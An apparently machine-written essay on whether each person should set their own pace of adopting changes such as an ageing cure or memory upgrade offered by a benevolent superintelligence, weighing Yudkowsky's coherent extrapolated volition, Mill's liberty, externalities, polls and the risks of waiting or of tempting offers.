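# Letting each person choose their own pace of change under a superintelligence

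## The question of pace when a superintelligence could change everything at once

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in every field that matters. If one existed, worked as intended and meant people well, it could offer cures, new abilities and new institutions faster than many people would want them. The pace of change is how quickly a person or community adopts new technologies, changes to body or mind, and new ways of living. Slow research, high costs and a shortage of experts have always limited that pace. Without those limits, people would have to decide who sets the pace and whether it has to be the same for everybody.

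Suppose that a safe cure for ageing, a memory upgrade and a new form of schooling all reach one street in the same month. A widow of 81 takes the cure within the week, while the man next door, who is 50 and healthy, declines it because he believes that a life ought to have an end. The memory upgrade changes the brain so that people can recall whatever they have read. One lawyer on the street wants it at once, but a colleague at her firm fears she would no longer be quite herself. The new schooling teaches children in two years what used to take ten. Some parents enrol their children, some refuse, and some want to see how the first pupils turn out.

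Suppose a superintelligence offers a group of neighbours a safe cure and a memory upgrade that works, and truthfully answers all their questions. They have the facts right but still disagree about how quickly to change, and some of them are affected by what the others choose. A man who refuses the cure loses little when the widow next door takes it, but a lawyer who refuses the upgrade will soon compete for promotion against a colleague who forgets nothing.

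In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the most gifted people at almost everything, and he counted wisdom and skill in dealing with others as well as scientific talent. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote this early definition in their reference entry on the term. Wisdom and social skills matter for pace because a system that had them could foresee how people would react to a change as well as how to bring it about. Even a superintelligence would have limits. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a superintelligence would play perfectly but still could not win against a careful human, because no better move exists. Some of the conflicts on the street have a similar limit, since even the cleverest adviser could not get two lawyers the same single promotion.

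A cure for ageing shows how large the changes could be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Remaining life expectancy would then be roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years, compared with about 40 for the average person alive today. Marriage, careers and inheritance took their present form among people who expected to live only decades more.

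### What people would want on reflection

In a well-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a benevolent superintelligence should at first follow humanity's extrapolated volition. A person's or humanity's extrapolated volition is what they would want with more knowledge, more thought and more maturity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. For humanity as a whole, the system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that nearly everyone would want protection from a murderous AI, so the system should provide it, but people would still differ about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

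What people would want on reflection, their extrapolated volition, can differ from the pace they now choose. A man who refuses a cure, for example, might want it after a long conversation. Yudkowsky called this gap "distance". A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree on hearing it explained, at medium distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and at long distance if the person's present self could not make sense of it. He wrote that between humans, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He did not apply that rule to a superintelligence, which he thought called for different precautions. A system guided by extrapolated volition might therefore make a change that a person has not asked for, while an opt-in rule would wait for the person to ask.

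### Yudkowsky on slowness and background rules

Yudkowsky wrote little about pace in his 2004 paper, mostly in his answers to readers' questions at the end. One reader was uneasy that the system could coerce people who wanted only to run their own lives. Yudkowsky replied that he had once been a strict libertarian who would have ruled out even the smallest effect on a person without consent, but was no longer sure. He then gave his one piece of advice to humanity for the time after a superintelligence arrives: "Take it sloooow." Another reader asked why humanity should not improve itself, with no outside system to fix its problems. He answered that the best solution he could imagine was for humanity to live under its own extrapolated volition for a time, as a "breathing space to grow up". He also guessed that people would want the system to give civilisation emergency first aid and leave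 them to do their own work and decide their own futures.

None of this sets a speed, since people may ignore the advice and the breathing space has no stated length. But Yudkowsky did have a reason to expect trouble from haste. He wrote that something about the future will horrify the people of the present because things get better. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, where even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Those changes took two centuries, and nobody lived through all of them. With a superintelligence and a cure for ageing, the same people could live through changes that large from beginning to end.

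He wanted a superintelligence to choose a small set of universal background rules and keep out of the details of individual lives. By rules he meant regularities like those of nature, not legislation. His example was the present rule that people weaken with age and die, which he would gladly reverse. He thought people should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time, predict what follows from them, and use them for their own purposes.

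Yudkowsky developed the reasoning in a later essay, *Free to Optimize*. Suppose an AI wants a woman to have at least $1,000,000, foresees that she will earn $999,750, and gives her the missing $250. If she had earned nothing, the AI would have given her the whole million, so her work made no difference to how much she ended up with. An AI that gave her a flat $1,000,000 and left would have helped her far more and constrained her less, because every dollar she earned afterwards would add to her total. Stable rules, such as the law of gravity, help in this second way, because people can learn how they work and use that knowledge to build things like aeroplanes, rather than praying for favours.

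A commenter on the essay objected that the improvements people want may be too intricate for simple rules, so running them would still require a mind. The objection has some force when applied to pace. "Nobody receives the cure without asking" is a simple rule, but one that also protected the slower lawyer from the faster one would be much harder to write and even harder to learn.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky preferred to change people's surroundings before changing people, and thought that people should change slowly, at "some eudaimonic rate", meaning a rate that suits a flourishing life. This order is awkward for letting people choose their own pace, because someone who can decide for herself when to alter her memory still cannot decide alone when her shared surroundings change. People can move at their own speed within background rules, but a change to the rules themselves reaches everyone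 on the same day, unless the rule grants a choice, such as "people age until they ask to stop".

Yudkowsky himself gave these remarks little weight. He distinguished the procedure the AI starts with, which he called the "initial dynamic", from the world people would then live in, which he called a Nice Place to Live. The initial dynamic is meant to find out what humanity wants, which might be an entirely different system. He treated background rules as part of the Nice Place to Live and kept them out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, added ways to go wrong, and would be hard to remove once built in. He similarly saw a system that follows each individual's wishes as a possible destination but a bad place to start. His views were also changing quickly. He had first proposed that the system should need much wider agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, which would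 itself have slowed change. Within two days he had moved that rule, too, from the initial dynamic to the Nice Place to Live.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to speculate at all about the world a superintelligence would produce while the technical problem of building a safe AI remained unsolved. Members of his mailing list had to donate before arguing about it. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of discussion, and $1,000 bought a pass until the superintelligence arrived. His complaint that such speculation was premature no longer applies if one assumes, for the sake of argument, that the superintelligence works, but his worry about building guesses into its foundations still does. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from 2008, Yudkowsky still pictured a good superintelligence that sets up better rules and fades into the background, but he still held that he had no right to program that picture in. The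 economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that many people would see an attempt to put them under even such a well-meant system as an act of war.

### Three answers to "how fast?"

The simplest answer is for each change to reach everyone at the same time, on a schedule that nobody can leave, so that neighbours stay level with each other. But some people gain more from speed than others. Bostrom works this out for the launch of a superintelligence that might prove fatal, a date that everyone would have to share. In his model, waiting makes the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime, at present about 170,000 a day. The old, the sick and the poor should therefore prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable. If the superintelligence were benevolent and the cure safe, this particular conflict would disappear, because everyone counting healthy life-years should want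 the cure now. The man next door to the widow is not counting life-years, so he would still disagree with her once the risk was gone, and no single date for taking the cure would suit them both.

People could also set the pace collectively, through a vote, a treaty or some other common procedure, and revise it later. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, takes this approach. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement is about whether to build superintelligence at all, but a government could set the same conditions for a memory upgrade. Coherent extrapolated volition is also a collective procedure, though an unusual one, because it considers what people would want on reflection and weighs the strength of their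 preferences as well as their numbers. Yudkowsky allowed that a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Under any such procedure, the people who lose must live at a pace that others chose, which they would probably accept more easily for the route of a motorway than for whether they may stop ageing.

Self-chosen speeds remove the need for a common schedule. Either each person opts in to each change, or each community sets its own rules, as in the "archipelago" designs for a world of many self-governing communities. A slow adopter takes up changes later than most people and a fast adopter earlier, and neither needs the other's permission. The widow can have her cure and the man next door his natural lifespan without having to agree about death, but this approach works less well for the two lawyers.

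Yudkowsky's sketch combines these answers by having humanity settle the background rules together and letting individuals choose within them. Deciding which changes to leave to individuals is harder, and depends on how much one person's choice affects other people.

### How far one person's choice reaches

Economists call the effect of a choice on people who had no part in it an externality. In *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) notes that decisions to consume, produce or invest often have such effects, and that large externalities are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. The size of their externalities is also a good way to sort the changes a superintelligence might offer.

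A person can adopt some changes alone. A cure for arthritis is about as clear a case as there is, because it relieves the pain in the patient's hands without affecting the neighbours. A cure for ageing is also such a change if one widow takes it, but the case is less clear if a billion people do. A professor with 1,400 years ahead of him may never retire, and the younger scholar waiting for his chair has a grievance whether or not she takes the cure herself.

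Other changes affect even the people who refuse them. The lawyer who declines the memory upgrade remembers as well as she did the month before, but her employer can now compare her with people who remember better. A good memory was in part a positional good, valued because few others had a better one. With the new schooling, once most families have moved their children, the old school may have too few pupils to stay open, which would leave parents who meant to wait with nowhere to send theirs. In both cases people keep the right to refuse, but refusing puts them at a greater disadvantage as more of their neighbours accept.

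A superintelligence could perhaps remove such effects altogether by sealing people off from one another. But people affect each other without permission all the time, and Yudkowsky had come to think that if they could not, a good deal of human nature would disappear, including some worth keeping.

Some changes can't be confined to the people who choose them. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and those who lived downwind had never agreed to the test. If a new technology let any household make a similarly powerful weapon, it would endanger even a community that didn't have the technology.

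A benevolent superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than the bomb's designers, but even without mistakes, people could not each choose their own pace for some changes. If it offered a safe way to cool the climate, either people who wanted to wait would live in a climate they did not ask for, or people who wanted the change sooner would live with the heat, because everyone shares one atmosphere. The arrival of a superintelligence would also affect everyone at once, which is why Bostrom looks for the best date and the signatories of the statement want a single ban.

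Choosing your own pace is easiest for changes you can take up alone. When a change can't be confined to the people who choose it, individual pacing is impossible and everyone has to share one pace, whoever sets it. The memory upgrade and the new school are harder to classify. Each person on the street can choose whether to take them up, but the value of that choice depends on how many others choose the same.

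## Arguments for letting each person set their own pace

Four arguments support letting each person set their own pace of change. People are entitled to govern their own lives, they want to change at different speeds, slow adopters can learn from fast ones, and people who value an ordinary life should be able to keep it. The arguments apply to different changes, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

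### Governing one's own life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Taking or refusing a treatment mostly affects the patient. If both claims are true, nobody may force an adult to take a cure for ageing or keep it from an adult who wants it. Mill applied his rule to public opinion as well as law, since neighbours can make a person's life miserable even if the law leaves that person alone.

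Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement, extended this reasoning to changes of body and mind under the name "morphological freedom". He argued that people need their bodies for whatever they want to do with their lives, so a right to live as one sees fit must include a right to alter one's body. It equally includes a right to leave one's body alone, so it protects slow adopters as much as fast ones. In defending the right to refuse, Sandberg was thinking partly of disabled people, whom a society with powerful treatments might press to become "normal".

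The claim that a treatment mostly affects the patient is the weaker of the two. It is true of the arthritis cure but not of the memory upgrade, which hurts the promotion chances of the lawyer who declines it. Mill wrote that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession gains from other people's loss, but that the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By that standard, her rival may take the upgrade. But Mill tolerated this harm because he believed open competition is good for people in general. That is an empirical claim about economies, and it may not hold once success depends more on upgrades than on effort.

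People may also choose without knowing enough. Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, and he might not fall, the official should warn him and let him decide. Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B, is in much the same position. A superintelligence that can explain anything to anyone would nearly always have time for a warning, so it would rarely have this excuse for using force.

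The argument is harder to apply to changes that remove the power to change again. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A fast adopter might ask for a mind that could never want to reconsider. Mill's reasoning counts against granting that request, so a right to govern one's own life does not cover every speed a person might choose. The man who refuses the cure also loses his later choices, because he dies, but he does not put himself under anyone else's will.

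### People want different speeds

The argument from disagreement is that even well-informed neighbours want different things, so any single speed can suit only some of them. If a change does not require everyone to move together, forcing a common speed on the rest wrongs them for no good reason.

Suppose one neighbour wants a change now, another wants it in five years and a third wants it in twenty. If they must share a date, the best overall fit is five years from now. The first neighbour then gets the change five years too late and the third gets it fifteen years too soon, a total mismatch of 20 years. Separate dates would let all three have the change when they want it. For any group with differing wishes, separate dates fit better than a shared one, as long as nobody minds when the others change.

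Polls offer some evidence that people disagree about the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the speed was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). With those shares, two adults picked at random would give different answers about half the time. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to think AI was developing too fast.

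Other polls from 2026 show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found a modest difference by age, with 28% of adults under 45 saying the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

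These figures are weak support for self-chosen speeds. The AP-NORC pollsters asked how fast AI was developing in the country, not how soon respondents would adopt a change themselves. Someone can think the AI industry is reckless and still want a cure for her arthritis tomorrow. The respondents were also living with AI that might go wrong, and about eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping it under human control as a high priority. Nobody knows how many would still want to slow down if a superintelligence were known to be safe. Taken at face value, the 64% majority better supports a slower common speed than separate ones. Even that is uncertain, because "too fast" covers both people who want a slight delay and people who want AI to stop altogether.

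The argument from disagreement works for changes that a person can take up alone, but it has little force for cooling the climate. A defender of a common speed can object that people who lose a fair vote have not been wronged. Drivers who would like to go faster, for example, still accept the speed limit. But drivers need a common limit because they share the road, while people with arthritis do not need a common date for treatment. For the memory upgrade, people would first have to settle whether the two lawyers are more like drivers or patients.

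### Learning from people who go first

Nobody can be sure what a deep change will do to a marriage or a town over thirty years. If some people adopt it early, others can see how the early adopters' lives turn out before deciding. A change that everyone adopts on the same day leaves no unchanged group for comparison, and any mistake affects everybody.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a related argument about whole societies in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He proposed aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compared this to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. More precisely,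 a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia would need includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still open, and people who are able and willing to reflect on their values. He preferred viatopia to designing a perfect society now, because earlier generations were sure of utopias that their descendants found appalling. He also preferred it to solving urgent problems one at a time, which would give no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom first. In a footnote, he connected viatopia with the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal for many communities and with MacAskill's own earlier idea of a "morally exploratory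 world", in which free individual choice would let the best societies win out over time.

A society can keep its options open without letting each person choose. A government could draw lots, so that some towns receive the new schooling this year and others in ten years. People might even learn more this way. If the first lawyers to take the memory upgrade are the ones who enjoy novelty, their satisfaction is weak evidence of how a cautious colleague would feel. The value of learning is a reason to want people to change at different speeds, but only the argument from autonomy explains why individuals should choose their own. MacAskill also wanted structures that people could not easily overturn, which would mean stopping anyone whose choices threatened to close off everyone else's.

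Learning from early adopters also has limits, because some effects appear only when almost everyone has adopted a change. The first thousand people to stop ageing would not show what happens to young scholars when no professor retires.

A commenter on the essay raised a more basic objection, that a safe superintelligence would surely be better at answering such questions than people are. If it could predict how the memory upgrade would affect a particular lawyer, she would not need to watch her colleagues first. This is convincing for side effects, which a superintelligence might well know before anyone took the upgrade, but less so for decisions that people have not yet made. Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for cases where even a very good forecast of what someone will want gives only odds, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He thought that where humanity's course has a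 wide spread, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

### What waiting costs

Some people have little time left to wait for evidence. If a person's yearly risk of death is *r*, the chance of dying during a wait of *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An 81-year-old widow faces a yearly risk of roughly 5%, so if she waits ten years for the cure for ageing, her chance of dying first is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

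| Yearly risk of death | Dies during a 1-year wait | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The widow's risk is higher than the table shows, because the risk of death rises with age. If her yearly risk began at 5% and grew by 9% a year (doubling about every eight years), her chance of dying within the ten years would be about 55%. With the cure, it would be 0.7%, at the yearly risk of 0.07% that Bostrom assumes for a rejuvenated person, so almost all of her risk comes from the delay.

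These numbers weaken some of the reasoning about keeping options open. Refusing a cure can close off more options than taking it, even if refusing feels cautious, because death is permanent and the cure could perhaps be stopped later. Suppose the cure might have a hidden fatal flaw, which doctors could remove after ten years of other people using it. If the widow only wants to maximise her chance of being alive and cured, she should wait only if the flaw is more than 40% likely. For someone with a 0.1% yearly risk of dying, the threshold is 1%. If the cure is known to be safe, waiting makes neither of them safer.

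However, the same numbers also support letting people choose their own speeds over a common delay. A ten-year wait that would do almost no harm to a healthy young adult could kill the widow, so a single date would suit them badly even if they shared the same values and trusted the same evidence. The man next door does not regard the years he gives up as a loss, so although he should see the table before he decides, it does not show that his decision is wrong.

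Some people would wait without having chosen to. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He called that timing reasonable but said it would take a huge effort. An 81-year-old who is waiting only because the cure has not reached her has about the same risk as the widow in the table.

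### Keeping an ordinary life

Some people who discuss the far future speak of a "right to normalcy", a moral right to go on living an ordinary life in a biological body on Earth. The argument for it starts from people's attachment to particular things, such as their own street, work and way of growing old. They may mourn what they lose even if its replacement is better by every general measure. If they can keep these things without burdening others much, others should let them.

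The essay *Stratified Utopia* explains why letting each person set their own pace might take little away from others. It separates "mundane" values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. Mundane values need only resources on a human scale. People could therefore keep the Earth and its surroundings for ordinary life while those with exotic aims took the distant galaxies, and each side would get about 99% of what it wanted. The essay also proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", under which nobody who imagines the best future should mourn the loss of anything. It puts the chance of such an arrangement coming about at only about 5%.

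*Stratified Utopia* also considers dividing up time instead of space, so that ordinary life has the first million years and exotic projects take over everywhere afterwards. It rejects this because someone would eventually have to tell the people living ordinary lives that their time was up. The same objection applies to any plan that offers a long delay instead of a choice. For example, a law that postpones the memory upgrade for everyone by thirty years does little for a person who never wants it.

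A gradual transition may matter even to people who would like the result. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky warns that even a good future would horrify people of the present if they were dropped into it without adapting slowly. Someone might be happy in the world of 2100 after decades of getting used to it, but miserable if she had to start living in it next week.

But much that people once considered normal was cruel. The same essay gives the example of setting a cat on fire, which was popular entertainment in the sixteenth century. An appeal to normal life would have protected that too. Even the most ordinary layer of *Stratified Utopia* leaves out factory farming and extreme poverty. A right to keep one's way of life would need to exclude harm to others, as Mill's liberty does, and "others" would have to include animals.

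It is also unclear what a right to normalcy would preserve. Economic growth of about 2% a year is normal in rich countries, and over 300 years it multiplies an economy roughly 380 times. A person who wants things to stay normal may want the world to stay as it is today, or to keep changing at the rate she is used to. These wishes soon lead to very different worlds.

The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal are a common test case. They live apart from the modern world, and outsiders are not allowed near their island. Writing About Our Generation's *Two Islands and the Two Ways of Being Human* describes how the Indian anthropologist Triloknath Pandit stayed in his boat or stood in the water when he brought the islanders gifts. Many people feel it would be wrong to drop a crate of smartphones on the island, even though the islanders could ignore them. If they are right, a superintelligence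 should perhaps show similar restraint toward people who want to be left alone.

Critics of this analogy reply that rights belong to the individual islanders, not to their culture, and that each islander should be able to make an informed choice about how to live. At present outsiders cannot offer that choice without disrupting the islanders' lives and probably making them worse, which is a good reason to stay away. A superintelligence might be able to offer it gently, and on this view it should if it can. Otherwise a young woman on the island who would have loved to study astronomy never finds out that she could, because other people value the island as it is.

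The reply seems right about who holds the rights, but it makes continuity harder to guarantee. If half of the islanders accept the offer and leave, those who stay may have too few people to hunt with, marry and tell the old stories to. They would then lose the life they chose, although nobody forced them to change. Applying the argument from continuity can protect a person from being forced to change, but it can't guarantee her the company she needs to stay the same unless others give up their right to leave.

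### The opt-out problem

All four arguments assume that people will choose reasonably well, or at least that their mistakes are their own affair. Amodei described one way this could go wrong, "the opt-out problem". The people least able to make good decisions might refuse the technologies that would help them decide better. They would then refuse the next improvement too, and the gap between them and everyone else would keep growing until they formed a "dystopian underclass".

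Suppose that 100 people choose well and 100 choose badly, and that a superintelligence offers all of them an aid that would make anyone a good chooser. If 90 of the good choosers accept but only 50 of the bad ones do, then 50 of the 60 people who refuse are bad choosers, whom the aid would have helped most. Whether repeating the offer reduces that number depends on why they refused. If half of the remaining bad choosers accept each time, the 50 shrink to 25, then to about 12, and soon to almost none. But if they refused out of a settled distrust of AI, all 50 will still refuse at the tenth offer.

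Amodei did not think it ethical to coerce people, so he proposed improving public understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI. He also expected the problem to fade, because he thought movements against technology had historically been "more bark than bite", since most people eventually adopt new technologies when they can choose individually. He thought the technologies people do hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

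If Amodei is right about the history, individual choice has an advantage, because a sceptic who refuses a cure does not deny it to everyone else, as a sceptical majority can. But he gave few examples, and although most people adopt new technologies in the end, some may do so only to keep up with others, not because they want them. His remedy also has a gap, because people who refuse AI out of distrust are unlikely to be reassured when an AI explains why they should trust it.

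The opt-out problem is also easy to overstate, because a refusal can express a person's values. The man next door may reason perfectly well and still think that a life should end. One could distinguish his refusal from a mistake by asking whether he would readily change his mind on hearing the facts. If he would, there is what Yudkowsky called a short distance between his decision and his volition. Someone who refuses the cure because he thinks it contains poison is a short distance from accepting it. He needs a truthful conversation, and an opt-in rule can require one before it treats his refusal as settled. Forcing the decision aid on him would require an authority to decide who reasons too badly to refuse, and that authority could then overrule almost anyone who disagreed with it.

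### Whether a superintelligence could start with individual choice

Someone who accepts the four arguments might want a superintelligence that serves each person separately from the start. A reader asked Yudkowsky why the system should not grant each person their own wish and let anyone who prefers majority rule opt into it. He answered that individual choice would make sense as the final arrangement but could not be the initial one.

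Even a system that serves people separately needs rules about who counts as a person, where one person's domain ends, and how to settle conflicts between wishes. Since each person's wishes would govern only that person's share, nobody could change these shared rules, and the programmers' first version would last forever. A collective procedure can revise its own rules, including by handing power to individuals. Yudkowsky therefore called the passage from collective to individual choice "a one-way hatch". If humanity started with the collective procedure, people could decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He worried about infants for a similar reason, since it is hard to tell from their present wishes whether they want to grow up.

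Returning to collective rule is more feasible than this suggests. People who govern their own lives can still sign treaties, pool their property and bind themselves to a common vote. But they cannot bind anyone who refuses to join, and among 8 billion people somebody almost certainly will. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 0.03%. Individuals could therefore rebuild collective rule for nearly everyone, which would be enough to run a school system but not to manage the climate.

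The programmers could avoid the trap by adding an amendment rule to an individual system, such as one that lets a 95% majority change how wishes interact. This would work, but it puts a collective procedure at the base of the system, so anyone who proposes it largely concedes Yudkowsky's point. His argument is sound against a purely individual system that nobody can amend, but it is much weaker against a constitution that strongly protects personal choice and can still be changed.

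A collective procedure also might never hand power over. The majority might like being in charge, or might sincerely conclude that nobody should live past 200. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different stable outcomes, and was content with that as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. A slow adopter has more reason to worry, because she could be in the minority in all of those outcomes. If the majority grants her the right to set her own pace, it can later take that right away. If it makes the right permanent to reassure her, any mistake in the wording also becomes permanent. Yudkowsky rejected an individual start because of this danger.

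Starting collectively also puts everyone on the same pace while the procedure runs. If humanity spent ten years working out its background rules and withheld the cure until it finished, the widow would face the 40% chance of dying shown in the table. To avoid this, the cure would have to be available in the meantime, or the procedure would have to be quick. The Forethought essay gives some reason to expect that it could be quick, since a superintelligence would do so much thinking that a period of reflection might not need to last long.

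Individual choice would be simplest if no one could affect anyone else without consent. Yudkowsky doubted that people should want this. He guessed that a large majority, himself included, might on reflection still let people affect one another in some ways without consent. But he left the decision to humanity and acknowledged that most people might fear one another enough to "rule out the smallest touch".

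His doubt is well founded in the case of pace. Suppose the lawyer who wants the memory upgrade needed consent from everyone it would affect. Her colleague would refuse, as would anyone else hoping for the same promotion, so the slowest person at the firm would set the pace for all of them. A complete ban on nonconsensual effects would turn each person's right to go slowly into a veto over everyone who wants to go faster. The only other way to enforce the ban would be to separate the two lawyers so completely that neither could notice how the other had changed, and they could then no longer work at the same firm or live on the same street.

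## Individual opt-in: defaults, waiting periods and tempting offers

Under an opt-in rule, a change reaches a person only if that person asks for it, so whoever wants to change most slowly can't veto changes for everyone else. But the rule leaves several details open, and how much it protects people depends on how a superintelligence fills them in.

### Silence, repetition and reversal

Under opt-in, people who never respond stay as they are, whereas under opt-out they undergo the change. Someone with firm views can get what she wants either way, but many people have no firm views or never act on them. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that switched its pension savings plan from opt-in to opt-out. Of the employees hired after the switch, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. If people were as passive about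 a memory upgrade, the default would determine whether more than a third of them received it.

One reason to treat silence as refusal for changes to the mind is that a person who hasn't had a memory upgrade can still ask for it next year, but may be unable to reverse it once it's done. This default works less well when someone arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die within the hour without treatment. Doctors generally treat such patients unless they know the patient would have refused, and a superintelligence could do the same. Someone who thinks a life ought to have an end would then need to record in advance which treatments he refuses.

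A default also spares people from having to ask, which can strain a relationship. Some engaged couples would like a prenuptial agreement but never raise it, because the request might anger the other person. They would rather the law supplied one automatically. Similarly, a husband who asks for the cure for ageing after his wife has refused it is in effect telling her that he means to outlive her by a thousand years. If everyone received the cure unless they declined it, he would not have to ask, and she would have to explain her refusal instead.

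The rule must also limit how often anyone repeats an offer. Suppose a woman does not want an upgrade, but on any given day there is a 1% chance that she would say yes out of tiredness or temper. If the superintelligence asks her once, she will almost certainly refuse. If it asks every week for ten years, the chance that she accepts at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵²⁰, or more than 99%, because one yes is enough no matter how often she has refused. To correct this, she could decide how long her refusal should stand, and the superintelligence would not raise the subject again until that period ends.

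Finally, people need to know what they can undo. A patient might be able to stop taking the cure and begin to age again. Removing a memory upgrade is harder, since she might lose whatever she had learned with it. Changes to what a person wants are the hardest to reverse, because she would no longer ask a superintelligence to restore her, even if it could easily do so.

The decision to opt in must also be the person's own. Doctors check that a patient understands the treatment, is fit to decide and is free from pressure. A superintelligence could explain a treatment better than any doctor, and could probably tell when someone is drunk or in despair. Freedom from pressure is harder to ensure, partly because other people's choices can push someone to accept and the superintelligence could itself be extremely persuasive.

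### Options that do harm even when nobody takes them

In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an extra option can harm people even if they are free to ignore it, because choosing takes effort. He accepted that it would not harm a perfectly rational agent, which could always keep what it had. To show how options make choosing harder, he pointed out that anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were always the winning one. A commenter described the effort in terms of information. Choosing among 64 dishes takes at least six yes-or-no judgements about one's own tastes, any of which could be wrong, but copying one of four friends takes only two.

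Yudkowsky also relied on psychological research, some of which has not held up well. He cited the psychologist Barry Schwartz, who argued that more choice can make people less satisfied. People feel losses roughly twice as strongly as gains, so a diner who picks one dessert from fourteen may dwell on the thirteen he gave up. But *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, though the results varied a good deal. Yudkowsky also recalled an experiment in which people who had resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea behind it, that self-control uses up a limited supply of energy, in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect.

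Another of his examples, which does not depend on these experiments, is a computer game with a corridor, always in view, that leads past every enemy to the end of the level. A player who never uses the corridor still knows during every fight that he could have skipped the fight. In the same way, a woman who spends ten years learning the violin may enjoy it less if she could have the skill by this evening. An opt-in rule cannot help her, because she knows about the shortcut even if no one offers it again. She would have to live somewhere that did not allow the shortcut, perhaps behind a firewall that limited what she heard about it.

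This loss is real but modest compared with what the violin shortcut would give people who never had ten years to spare. It is a better reason to let people avoid offers they do not want to hear than to withhold the offers from everybody.

### Offers that ruin the people who accept them

Yudkowsky discussed a more serious danger in *Devil's Offers*, published the same month. His example was John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which the hero, Phaethon, comes of age and gains command of an AI that will alter his mind in any way he asks. The law allows every peaceful activity. Phaethon's father warns him that a man can delete his own judgement in one rash moment, after which no one may restore it against his will. This is opt-in with no safeguards, and Yudkowsky thought it would be dangerous for human beings to live this way. They would have to resist temptation all their lives, and even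 those strong enough to do so might not want to need that strength.

Over a long enough life, even a small daily chance of accepting a ruinous offer is likely to ruin someone. Suppose a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each day. Her chance of holding out for a century, about 36,525 days, is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵²⁵, or about 2.6%. Over the 1,400 years she might live at Bostrom's death rate for rejuvenated people, the chance is effectively zero. Even if the daily risk were one in a million, her chance of lasting 1,400 years would be about 60%.

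The calculation assumes that everyone is equally tempted. If half the population were immune and the other half had a daily risk of 2 in 10,000, the average risk would be the same, but about half the population would last the century. Nearly everyone in the tempted half would still be ruined, and people might not know beforehand which half they were in.

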